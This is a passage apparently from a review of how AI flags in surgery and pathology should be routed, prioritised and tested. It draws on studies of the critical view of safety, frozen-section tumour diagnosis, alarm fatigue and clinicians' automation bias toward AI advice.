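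The team then simulated frozen-section diagnosis with 68 slides, seven of them lymphomas. Working alone, a pathologist with one year's experience identified four of the seven lymphomas and 51 of the 61 gliomas, but got all 68 slides right in combination with LGNet. A pathologist with ten years' experience made three errors alone and one in combination. LGNet alone made only two errors, so the study could not show that either combination was better than the model. The slides came from the hospital that had supplied the training data, and the combined diagnoses did not guide any operation.

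A combined probability is a poor replacement for a conflict flag because it hides the disagreement. A surgeon who saw only the combined 0.91 would not know that the pathologist was sure of the opposite diagnosis. The layer should keep both original judgements and show them to the reviewer.

### Surgeons and AI disagree about the critical view

Surgeons often believe they have achieved the critical view of safety (CVS) when reviewers disagree. *Critical View of Safety* (Blitzkow, Freitas and colleagues, 2024) followed 309 consecutive operations by one surgeon, who judged the view complete in 306 (99%). Specialists who rated photographs without seeing the patients' details accepted 247 (80%). Poor photographs explain part of the gap. The paper also cites a review of 65 videos from operations with complications. The surgeons' notes recorded the CVS in 80% of cases, and video reviewers confirmed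 it in 11%.

Alapatt and colleagues give overconfidence as one explanation for low CVS rates, and incomplete knowledge may be another. In *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a survey in China's Sichuan province, 85 of 105 surgeons understood the basic idea of the CVS, but only five knew all three conditions without error.

Dayan and colleagues compared surgeons' reports, the AI platform and expert review on the same 279 recorded operations. The platform was already in routine use at their hospital in Tel Aviv. Three surgeons reviewed every video twice, and their majority verdict was the reference:

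| | Surgeons' reports | AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the view as achieved | 258 | 154 |
| Experts disagreed | 59 | 10 |
| Recorded the view as not achieved | 9 | 125 |
| Experts disagreed | 2 | 63 |

Another 12 reports did not mention the CVS. The reports and the platform each matched the experts in 73.8% of the operations, but the reports recorded most of the incomplete views as complete, while the platform classified many complete views as incomplete.

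Given these totals, the report must have recorded a complete view while the platform recorded an incomplete one in at least 104 of the 279 operations. The experts agreed with the surgeon in 55 to 63 of these conflicts and with the platform in 49 to 59 (ranges, because only totals were published). Always siding with either the surgeon or the AI would not work as a rule, because it would have been wrong about half the time.

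Surgeons write these reports after the operation, often from templates that assume a complete view, so they may be more cautious when clipping than the reports suggest. The experts were also not unanimous in a quarter of the cases, where the majority decided the verdict. A conflict check would have missed any of the platform's ten false confirmations that the surgeon also accepted.

A better rule weighs the harm each mistake could cause. Before clipping, the surgeon has good reason to look again if either their own judgment or the AI's prediction raises doubt, since another look may take only seconds. A surgeon who has doubts should not proceed just because the AI predicts that clipping is safe. In brain surgery, continuing and stopping can both cause harm, so neither is a safe default.

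### Choosing a response

The first response to a conflict should usually be one that the surgeon can reverse. When an AI result and a pathologist disagree about a brain tumour, a new sample from another part of the lesion gives both new evidence. In the earlier example, the probability of lymphoma was 22%. An independent second sample that favoured lymphoma by a factor of 20 would raise it to 85%, while one that opposed lymphoma by the same factor would lower it to about 1%. A second pathologist can catch a misreading, but reviewing the same slide adds less than a new sample because any fault in the original sample remains. Taking more brain tissue carries some risk, however, so it makes sense to re-examine the existing sample first if time allows.

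In gallbladder surgery, the simplest response is a pause. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021) tested one in live surgery, without AI, in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*. They asked surgeons at a Strasbourg hospital to stop for five seconds before clipping and name the conditions for the critical view of safety (CVS) aloud to an assistant. They compared 171 operations from the year before with 172 from the year after. Excluding operations where the surgeon switched technique, the CVS rate rose from 15.9% to 44.1%. Surgeons also switched technique more often, in 15.7% of operations compared with 8.2%, and took almost six minutes longer to reach the first clip.

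The pause may not explain all of the improvement. Surgeons knew about the recordings, and nobody checked in the operating room whether they paused. The CVS rate reached almost 70% soon after the change but settled at about 45% within a year. No major bile duct injury occurred in either period, so the study cannot show whether the pause prevents them.

During the pause, the surgeon can look from another angle. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries* recommends checking the critical view of safety from both the front and the back. If the anatomy is still unclear, *Safe cholecystectomy multi-society practice guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, 2020) strongly recommends imaging the bile ducts during the operation. The usual method is cholangiography, an X-ray taken after injecting dye. However, *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites a study in which cholangiography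 was unclear or incomplete in 11% of patients and impossible in 15%, and did not identify any of three bile duct injuries.

The same review reports that a second surgeon could prevent up to 18% of injuries caused by mistaken anatomy. Brunt and colleagues advise surgeons to ask for help readily in difficult cases, though they rate the evidence as very low certainty and note that small hospitals may have only one surgeon available. They make no recommendation on having two surgeons at every operation.

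If the surgeon cannot achieve the critical view of safety, they can choose a safer procedure, such as removing only part of the gallbladder, but this also has risks. In one group of studies that Brunt and colleagues pooled, 657 partial removals by keyhole surgery resulted in one bile duct injury, but bile leaked afterwards in 28% of cases. In a second group, the leak rate was 9%. An AI output that conflicts with the surgeon's view is therefore enough to justify a pause, but not enough by itself to change the operation. Under the SAGES strategies, the operating surgeon makes that decision.

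### Conflicts with a guideline

A guideline gives advice, not evidence about a particular patient's anatomy, so software can turn it into a rule check but shouldn't include it in the odds calculation. For example, if the clip applier approaches the cystic duct before the surgeon has confirmed all three CVS conditions, the software prompts a pause. Each rule should list its source, version, date, scope and strength. Brunt and colleagues base the pause only on expert opinion, while their advice on imaging unclear anatomy is a strong recommendation, so displaying both in the same way would mislead the surgeon.

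A rule check depends on the accuracy of the observations it receives. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) divided each CVS condition into smaller checks written by experts. A model that handles images and text answered each check with yes or no and gave a reason, and the method combined the answers into a score using fixed weights. On recorded gallbladder frames, this improved the average recognition score by 12 to 14% over the best alternative prompting method. The three models tested were reliable on simple checks, such as whether an instrument blocked the view, but inconsistent on the anatomical details that determine whether clipping is safe. Splitting the rule into smaller checks therefore makes mistakes easier to find, but doesn't make the models' judgement of anatomy reliable.

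Language models could also answer a surgeon's questions about guidelines. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, proposes that such a system should make a clinical claim only when it can retrieve a current supporting source that it has permission to use. Otherwise it would defer to the clinician and record the reason, which could be that the question is outside its scope, the evidence is insufficient, the sources conflict, or it lacks a licence or mandate to answer. The surgeon would continue with normal care, and the system could still summarise relevant research if it stated the gap in the evidence.

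Mastari's design separates these guideline searches from the fast video model, which would continue to analyse the operation in real time. The system would consult guidelines only when an observation led to a recommendation, such as "convert to open surgery". It would not consult them for an observation alone, such as "the triangle is not clear".

The proposal is conceptual, and Mastari reports no clinical tests. Mastari also founded a company that develops specifications for such systems. Mastari cites a preprint on breast cancer decisions that gives some support to the proposal's central idea. In that study, adding a rule about which claims the evidence allowed reduced a language model's unjustified conclusions, while giving it access to documents did not.

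Mastari's example counts only guidelines less than five years old as current, though Mastari does not propose this as a universal limit. In late 2026, that limit would exclude the 2020 multi-society guideline on gallbladder surgery, so the system might defer on whether to pause before clipping. A hospital would do better to have a named clinician check whether each source still applies.

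## Sending the flag to the right person in time

A flag can protect the patient only if someone able to judge it sees it before the irreversible step. A hospital therefore has to decide, in order, which step to protect, how long a review may take, who is competent to do it, what that person sees, and what happens if nobody answers. The step determines how much time there is for review, which rules out some reviewers. A pathologist may have minutes to re-read a slide, but nobody outside the operating room can help in the few seconds before a clip closes.

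The table applies these choices to four kinds of flag. The times are rough guides, and each hospital would need to measure its own.

| Flag | Step to protect | Time for review | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical view of safety (CVS) may be incomplete | First clip | Seconds, or longer in a pause | Operating surgeon | Clean video and the condition in doubt | Do not clip |
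| AI and frozen section disagree on tumour type | Ending or extending the resection | Minutes | Pathologist | Slide, scan report and both diagnoses | Pause and call a second pathologist |
| Navigation display does not match the anatomy | Drilling or cutting | Up to about a minute | Operating surgeon | Displayed position and a landmark to touch | Stop relying on the display |
| Software predicts low blood pressure | None; the aim is to treat before the fall | A few minutes | Anaesthetist | Pressure trace, recent drugs and blood loss | Repeat the warning, then call a colleague |

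Navigation in spinal surgery can go wrong when soft tissue presses on an instrument or a tool slips off the bone at its entry point, according to *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery*. The surgeon can test the display by touching a known landmark with the instrument and seeing whether the instrument appears at that landmark on the screen.

### Time limits and defaults

The right default when a reviewer hasn't answered depends on what happens during the wait. In gallbladder surgery, waiting usually does little harm, so the surgeon should not place the clip without an answer. Software that only watches the video cannot stop the clip applier, so the team has to agree on this rule before the operation. In brain surgery, where neither stopping nor continuing is a safe default, the team should pause. With a blood-pressure warning, waiting itself endangers the patient.

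IEC (2020), an amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarm systems, describes how the person who receives an alarm can accept or reject responsibility for it. If they do neither within a set period, the system marks responsibility as undefined. A rejection can send the alarm to someone else, and a flagging layer should do the same with a flag that the recipient doesn't answer in time.

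The layer must also pass an unaccepted flag to a backup early enough for the backup to finish the review. Suppose the surgeon is ten minutes away from a step that depends on the tumour type. A pathologist needs four minutes to re-read the slide, and reaching a backup takes one. The first pathologist then has five minutes to accept the flag before the layer must pass it on.

The nearest reviewer may not be the most suitable. The LGNet study found that junior pathologists can miss many lymphomas, so a conflict about lymphoma should go to an experienced colleague if possible. Only the operating surgeon can respond quickly enough to a CVS flag, but he or she may be under the visual illusion that the flag is meant to catch. If doubt remains after another look, a second surgeon should examine the view.

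Small delays can make a correct flag useless. Suppose that after the clip applier enters the view, the software waits three seconds to confirm that a problem persists and takes one second to process the video. The surgeon then needs two seconds to notice the flag and five to check the anatomy. If the clip closes eight seconds after the applier enters the view, the surgeon has only two seconds for the five-second check.

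Starting the check when the surgeon asks for the clip applier could save much more time than speeding up the software, which would save a second or so. The IEC requires manufacturers to disclose the delays in alarm systems that pass alarms between devices, and a hospital should ask for the same figures for a flagging layer.

Evidence from outside surgery also suggests that response time matters. Rohatgi and Mathur describe a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was associated with lower hospital mortality when a clinician confirmed its alerts within three hours. This does not prove that quick confirmation saved lives, since teams that responded quickly may also have given better care in other ways.

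### Overlays, prompts, alarms and pauses

A continuous overlay colours or outlines anatomy on the live video, so the surgeon can see it without looking away. However, it can clutter the view and draw attention away from anything it does not mark. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four experiments on this problem in simulated or recorded surgery.

In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Only one of the 15 who used an overlay noticed either, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary view, although the overlay group steered more accurately. In another experiment, nine of ten novices without guidance noticed an unexpected surgical clip, compared with two to four of the ten in each guided group.

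The groups were small, and an experiment in which surgeons only watched a video found no substantial difference. Hults and colleagues also question whether all the misses came from inattention, because some experiments used two unexpected objects, and noticing one could prompt people to look for the other. Still, the results are a good reason not to leave an overlay on throughout an operation.

Moving the guidance to another screen may not keep surgeons from missing important events. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests placing the guidance beside the surgical view, since even a perfectly aligned overlay can distract from such events. But in the clip experiment, only four of the ten novices with guidance on a separate screen noticed the clip, no better than most of the overlay groups. A second screen also makes the surgeon look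 away from the operation.

A prompt appears only at a chosen moment. IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a first-in-human study of one such system, planned for 40 patients with no comparison group. When the software detects that the surgeon has started dissecting the hepatocystic triangle, it displays a reminder on an auxiliary screen to pause and verify the CVS before cutting. Because it doesn't have to judge whether the view is safe, it is less likely to give false confirmation. But the reminder comes early, and the surgeon may have forgotten it by the first clip. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* cites a view that surgeons have two main moments to reflect, when they identify the landmarks at the start and when they make the final CVS check. A second prompt at the final check would cover both moments.

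An audible alarm can reach someone who is not looking at a screen, such as an anaesthetist preparing drugs, but it also interrupts everyone else in the room and cannot show where a problem is. *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026) reports a preliminary survey in which most surgeons preferred a coloured box on the video for warnings that an instrument was blocking the view. Others suggested text or voice prompts. The survey did not test which signal worked best.

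A required pause works even if the AI is confidently wrong or switched off. In Mascagni and colleagues' five-second pause study, the CVS rate rose from 7% to 39% among senior residents and from 29% to 51% among consultants. The rate later declined, perhaps because surgeons stopped pausing, which an automatic prompt might help prevent. The gallbladder guideline, as summarised in Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy*, recommends that surgeons confirm the view mentally. The Strasbourg surgeons instead named the conditions aloud, which gives an assistant a chance to disagree.

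For the CVS, the best design is probably to prompt a pause in every operation and run one AI check during the pause. A continuous overlay is harder to justify, and an audible alarm makes more sense for blood pressure than for the CVS.

### What the reviewer sees

A surgeon can easily read a green "safe" signal as permission to cut, although the model may only have recognised tissue that looks like the areas experts labelled safe in its training videos. That resemblance is not enough evidence to tell the surgeon whether cutting will cause harm.

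Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues, in *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, interviewed 20 operating-room staff about a display with "Go" and "No-Go" zones. One surgeon worried that false reassurance from a "Go" zone could lead to a bile duct injury. Some staff wanted a continuous overlay, while others preferred to switch it on and off. One person wanted to see the overlay only at 90% confidence or higher. That would reduce clutter, but it would hide the less confident predictions and still show the model's most confident mistakes. For the study, the staff watched video demonstrations and did not use the system in surgery.

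A safer display says what is uncertain and what to do about it, such as "Possible third structure: look again". When the software finds no problem, it should show only that it is running.

The reviewer also needs to see the video without the overlay, which can cover evidence that the AI is wrong. Cosma and colleagues recommend letting surgeons hide the overlay and document disagreement. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) describes live gallbladder operations in which one monitor showed the original camera view and another showed an AI-reframed view. Eye tracking showed that surgeons looked at the AI view more during the two phases it was designed for. Reviewers may therefore not look at the plain video just because it is available, so the display should return to it by default during a review.

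Recording disagreement with the AI should take one spoken phrase or one button pressed by a nurse. The record should distinguish a surgeon who looked and judged the AI wrong from one who never responded, because only an unanswered flag still needs review.

### Asking for the surgeon's judgement first

The layer could prompt the surgeon to assess the CVS before showing the AI's output, for the same reason that a pathologist should record a reading first. This order also fits a spoken pause, since the surgeon is already naming the conditions.

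The drawback is that people may stick to what they have just said. Rohatgi and Mathur describe a randomised trial in which access to a model's predictions did not make clinicians better at predicting complications after surgery, because they anchored to their own predictions. Surgeons also tend to report a complete view too readily, and saying so aloud could make it harder for them to change their minds.

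Asking about each condition separately may help. If a surgeon says that two structures enter the gallbladder, the software can then challenge that specific answer, for example by outlining a possible third. *Testing whether human review improves decisions* covers the experiments on automation bias. Regardless of their results, whether the software asks or warns first should depend on urgency. If it detects that the clip applier is closing on the common bile duct, it should warn the surgeon immediately.

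### How many flags are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 0.5% of operations, and the detector flags 90% of operations with the hazard (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of those without it (its specificity). In 10,000 operations, it would flag 45 of the 50 with the hazard and about 498 of the 9,950 without it. Only 45 of the 543 flags, or about 8%, would be true.

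| What the detector looks for | Specificity | True flags in 10,000 operations | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in 0.5% of operations | 95% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Hazard in 0.5% of operations | 99.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Incomplete CVS in 56% of operations | 95% | 5,040 | 220 | 96% |

The last row uses the share of incomplete views in Strasbourg after surgeons began pausing, and assumes the same 90% sensitivity. Most of those flags would be correct, but surgeons would see a flag in more than half of all operations, and very few of the flagged patients would otherwise have had a bile duct injury. A flag for an incomplete view therefore works better as part of a routine check than as an alarm.

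Checking continuously makes the problem worse. If software examines the video every second and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe seconds, it produces an average of 3.6 false flags an hour, or three in a 50-minute operation, before anyone merges repeats. If the errors were independent, only about 5% of operations would have no false flag. To keep 95% of operations free of them, the software could raise only about one false flag per 16 hours of surgery.

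These flags would add to an already distracting environment. *A Quantitative Analysis of Intraoperative Distractions and When They Occur* (Raftery, Emmanuel and Ramsay, 2024) recorded 1,095 distractions during 20 live operations in Aberdeen, or 15.6 an hour. Staff at the operating table had 11 an hour, so another 3.6 would add about a third. Their rate rose to 14.4 an hour while surgeons were removing tissue or joining the bowel. Raftery and colleagues cite a review that linked high levels of distraction to surgical errors and longer operations, though this does not show that distractions caused them.

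Too many flags will probably cause alarm fatigue, which the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) defines as slower or less frequent responses after excessive alarms. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* reported 600,452 monitor alarms in an intensive care unit over 31 days, and staff acted on 5% of them.

Nobody knows how many flags surgeons can tolerate. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Without a known limit, a hospital can track how long staff take to answer flags and what share they ignore.

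### Merging, waiting and setting priorities

Merging combines repeated flags about the same problem into one. If each false episode lasts six seconds, merging turns 3.6 flagged seconds an hour into 0.6 flags an hour. IEC classes alarm signals about a condition the operator already knows about as clinically nonactionable, which supports merging them. But merging by time alone can hide a new danger. If the software first flags fat in the triangle and then detects a third structure, the surgeon needs to see both flags. The layer should merge only flags with the same cause, and alert the surgeon again if the problem gets worse or the clip applier appears.

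A persistence check can also filter out brief flags. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second wait would have removed most of them, but a surgeon could clip and cut a duct in that time. A three-second rule can also miss real hazards. If the software recognises a hazard in 90% of frames taken one second apart, and its misses are independent, it will recognise it in three given consecutive frames only 73% of the time. The wait should therefore be shorter when the possible harm is greater.

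A flag's priority level determines how strongly it interrupts. IEC defines high priority as needing an immediate response that interrupts current work. Medium priority means staff need to respond promptly and change the current plan, and low priority means they need to be aware of something that may require action later. A doubtful critical view of safety (CVS) with the clip applier in view is high priority, while a slightly blurred slide may be low.

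A flag's priority should depend on the potential harm and the time left to act, because a model can be very confident about something unimportant. The right priority can also change during surgery. A disagreement about tumour type may be medium priority early in the resection but become urgent as the surgeon nears tissue that would be dangerous to remove. If the flagging layer doesn't raise the priority, a correct flag can wait behind less important ones.

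### Lost signals and busy reviewers

A blank screen can mean that the software found no problem or that it has stopped working. Cosma and colleagues advise surgeons to rely on their usual judgement when an output is missing, and never to treat that as evidence of safety. The display therefore needs to show a clear "not running" message whenever the software stops working, including when blood or an instrument blocks the camera. The nurses Lia and colleagues interviewed expected to handle setup and basic faults, and they asked for printed instructions and practice outside the operating room. Cosma and colleagues found that live studies reported downtime, alert frequency and overrides inconsistently, so there is little evidence on how often flags fail to arrive.

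Messages between rooms can fail without anyone noticing. The IEC distinguishes alarm systems that confirm delivery at each step, or raise a technical alarm if delivery fails, from information systems that do not guarantee delivery. A flag about a tumour conflict that could change the operation needs confirmed delivery. If it went to the pathologist as an ordinary text message, the surgeon could wait for a reply to a message that never arrived.

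The reviewer may be busy when a flag arrives. *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks* counted 1.5 interruptions an hour that made anaesthetists stop a task. It cites another study, with a broader definition, that recorded 13.8 distracting events an hour, rising to 30 in the recovery phase. A pathologist may be reading a slide from another operation. The layer should let reviewers decline a flag at once, so that a backup can start without waiting for the time limit. The surgeon should also see whether anyone has accepted the review, because "sent to pathology" alone can sound as though someone is already looking at the slide.

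## Testing whether human review improves decisions

A flag that reaches the right reviewer in time is useful only if it leads to a better decision, and an accurate model does not guarantee that. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Hospitals therefore need to test the clinician and the AI together.

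### From recorded cases to a controlled trial

Testing can move towards real surgery in stages, so that most failures appear before they can harm a patient:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Clinicians judge stored videos or slides with and without the AI | Whether the AI changes judgements for the better | How people act during an operation |
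| Silent running | The AI analyses live operations, but the surgical team does not see its output | Delays, breakdowns and how often it would raise a flag | How anyone responds to a flag |
| Simulation with planted errors | Clinicians work on a simulator, and some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong | How often people follow wrong advice | How often the AI is wrong in practice |
| Supervised use | Surgeons see the flags in a few operations, with an expert ready to step in | Whether the flags fit the work, and what unexpected problems arise | Whether patients do better than they would have otherwise |
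| Controlled trial | Chance decides which operations use the flags | Whether the flags change decisions or outcomes | Effects on rare injuries, unless the trial is very large |

Recorded cases let many clinicians judge the same operation, even one that ended in an injury. But these clinicians sit at a screen with nothing else to do, and they know they are being tested.

Silent running also exposes the software to the smoke, delays and equipment faults of a working operating room. Deacon and colleagues tested their tumour classifiers this way in Nottingham. The surgeon's decision is a poor reference standard at this stage. If the software would have flagged an incomplete critical view of safety (CVS) and the surgeon clipped without causing an injury, the flag could still have been right, because most patients with an incomplete view escape injury. Experts need to rate the video afterwards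 without knowing the software's output.

Simulated operations need planted errors because real ones are too rare to study, but no team should plant errors in a live operation. If an AI falsely confirms the view in 1% of simulated operations, 20 surgeons who each perform ten operations will see about two false confirmations. Planting them in 20% of operations raises that to 40. Surgeons who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice, so the team should show some of them far fewer errors.

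In supervised use, surgeons see the flags, and the team needs a rule for when to switch the software off. IHU Strasbourg's planned study of its pause reminder belongs to this stage.

In the Strasbourg pause study, the CVS rate rose without any AI. A controlled trial of AI flags should therefore have both groups of surgeons pause but show the flag to only one group. If only the surgeons who saw the flag paused, nobody could tell whether the pause or the flag had helped.

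The results of even a well-designed trial may not apply to other hospitals. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks possible polyps raised the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Reinke and colleagues cite a randomised trial in community practice in which such software did not improve the detection of clinically relevant adenomas. The software also led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures.

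### Counting corrected and spoiled judgements

The model's accuracy and calibration describe only half of the team. Five further measures describe how the clinician and the AI perform together:

- **Errors caught:** the share of wrong judgements, whether the AI's or the clinician's, that review corrects before anyone acts.
- **Correct judgements abandoned:** the share of initially correct judgements that the clinician changes to wrong ones.
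- **Review time:** the time from the flag to the decision, including the slowest responses, since a good average can hide answers that come after the clip.
- **Missed flags:** the share of flags that nobody answers before the irreversible step. The team should count dangers that the software never flagged separately.
- **Patient outcome:** injuries, repeat operations, loss of brain function or death.

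To count corrected and abandoned judgements, the team has to record what the clinician thought before seeing the AI output. Suppose surgeons judge 200 flagged cases, first alone and then with the AI's advice:

| Surgeon's first judgement | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The advice corrects 30 errors and turns 12 correct judgements into errors, a net gain of 18 that raises accuracy from 75% to 84%. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the advice were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. The two accuracy figures alone would not show that the advice made the decision worse for 12 patients.

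The 12 new errors can matter more than the 30 corrected ones. Suppose that 25 of the corrected errors were needless doubts about a safe view, and five were decisions to clip too early. Suppose also that in nine of the new errors, the surgeon had rightly doubted the view until the AI falsely reassured them. The advice would then have prevented five unsafe decisions to clip and caused nine, even though overall accuracy improved. Studies should therefore report changes towards clipping separately from changes away from it.

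The team also needs to examine a sample of unflagged cases, because surgeons may look less carefully when the software flags nothing. A study of flagged cases alone would miss any resulting errors.

### EUREKA and recordings of real injuries

Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, tested whether an AI overlay helps surgeons notice an injury. They used EUREKA, a commercial program that colours anatomy on surgical video. They randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five videos, either all with the overlay or all without it, and balanced the groups for experience in bowel surgery.

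Two videos showed injuries to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. A third showed an injury to the pancreas, and the other two showed similar operations without an injury. Each video lasted two to three minutes, and surgeons could watch it only once, without rewinding. They clicked when they thought an injury had occurred and chose its type from a list. They could also record an injury at the end of the video if they had not recognised it sooner.

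| Video | Correct with overlay | Correct without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Recognised while the injury was happening, with and without overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ureter injury, routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 17.3 (2.9 to 31.8) | 20.0% and 5.3% |
| B: no injury, near the ureter | 88.0% | 90.7% | −2.7 | – |
| C: ureter injury, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 22.7 (7.4 to 37.9) | 18.7% and 4.0% |
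| D: pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% | 6.7 (−7.4 to 20.8) | 32.0% and 32.0% |
| E: no injury, near the pancreas | 88.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 | – |

The overlay helped surgeons recognise the ureter injuries. In the routine operation, the original surgeon did not notice the injury, and doctors diagnosed it two days later. Even with the overlay, 60% of surgeons missed that injury, and only 20% recognised it during the ten seconds in which it happened. Ryu and colleagues also told participants to click once an injury had occurred, not when they feared one, so the study measures recognition of damage and provides little evidence about prevention.

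The result for the pancreas injury is inconclusive because a difference of 6.7 points could reflect a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study would need about 680 surgeons in each group instead of 75. The overlay did not cause significantly more false reports in either video without an injury.

Surgeons with Japan's advanced certificate in keyhole surgery recognised the injury in the pancreas video less often with the overlay (19 of 27, 70.4%) than without it (22 of 26, 84.6%). Surgeons without the certificate recognised it more often with the overlay (81.3% compared with 63.3%). The drop among certified surgeons was not statistically significant, but the difference in the overlay's effect between the two groups was (p = 0.035). Ryu and colleagues suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons,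 but call this speculative. They compared several subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, so a new study would need to confirm the pattern. The result is still a reason not to assume that an aid for trainees will also help experts.

The large number of surgeons cannot make up for having only three injuries. Ryu and colleagues also did not measure how accurately EUREKA outlined the organs in these videos. They did not compare it with a simple coloured mark either, so the overlay may have helped only by drawing attention to the right part of the screen. One of the researchers works for EUREKA's manufacturer, Anaut, but took no part in the statistical analysis.

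Evidence from gallbladder surgery is more limited. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, showed ten trainees ten-second clips and asked questions about the final frame. With an AI overlay, trainees correctly chose a safe place to start cutting 90% of the time, up from 58%, and correctly recognized the gallbladder's surface 92% of the time, up from 70%. The overlay marked the same landmarks that the questions were about, so the test partly measured whether trainees could read the overlay. The study also excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation, where trainees would need the most help.

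### When the AI is wrong

Neither of these overlay studies planted AI errors, so they provide little evidence about automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is older and does not involve surgery, but it tested the problem directly by including wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

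| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison uses different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to classify.

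*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* avoids this problem by comparing nine readers' assessments of the same scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions. Experience seems to protect against some wrong advice, though these groups were small and Dratsch and colleagues found much less protection.

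A planted-error study also needs a rule for what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That includes mistakes people would have made without the AI. Researchers can separate these from mistakes the AI caused by recording each person's judgement before showing the AI output.

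Wrong advice can also do harm without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed only their confidence, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A surgeon who already plans to clip could likewise become more certain after a false confirmation, without looking again. Simulations should therefore record the surgeon's confidence and whether they re-examined the anatomy, as well as the final decision.

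Dratsch's suggestions for reducing the bias, as reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities could help when the model is unsure, but 0.99 beside a wrong label might make the bias worse. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI.

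*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that come closer to surgical decisions. In one, surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. After seeing answers written by experts, they changed 7.57% of their ratings from yes to no, but only 2.59% from no to yes. This suggests that they had accepted plausible but wrong answers more often than they had rejected good ones. But some may have deferred to the experts, and judging written answers is very different from responding to a flag during an operation.

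In the other, 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. AI support raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but 45.5% of the remaining errors came from automation bias, meaning that clinicians trusted the AI too much. The researchers estimated that hiding outputs likely to mislead the clinician would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. This estimate supports holding back risky outputs, but it is not a trial result.

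### Radiologists and AI supporting each other

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps clinicians and also whether clinicians help the AI, which most studies leave out. Eleven radiologists each examined 100 recorded brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether part of the tumour would brighten after an injection of the dye. They did this with and without seeing a model's prediction. The researchers also gave the model the radiologists' predictions and confidence so that it could revise its own prediction.

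| Who gave the final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist with the model's support | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model with the radiologist's support | 84.1% |

The model helped eight of the 11 radiologists, made no difference to one and slightly reduced the accuracy of two. Even with its support, the radiologists were less accurate than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. Comparing only the top two rows would have made the partnership look like a success without revealing this problem. The radiologists' support raised the model's accuracy by 1.7 points, which could be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

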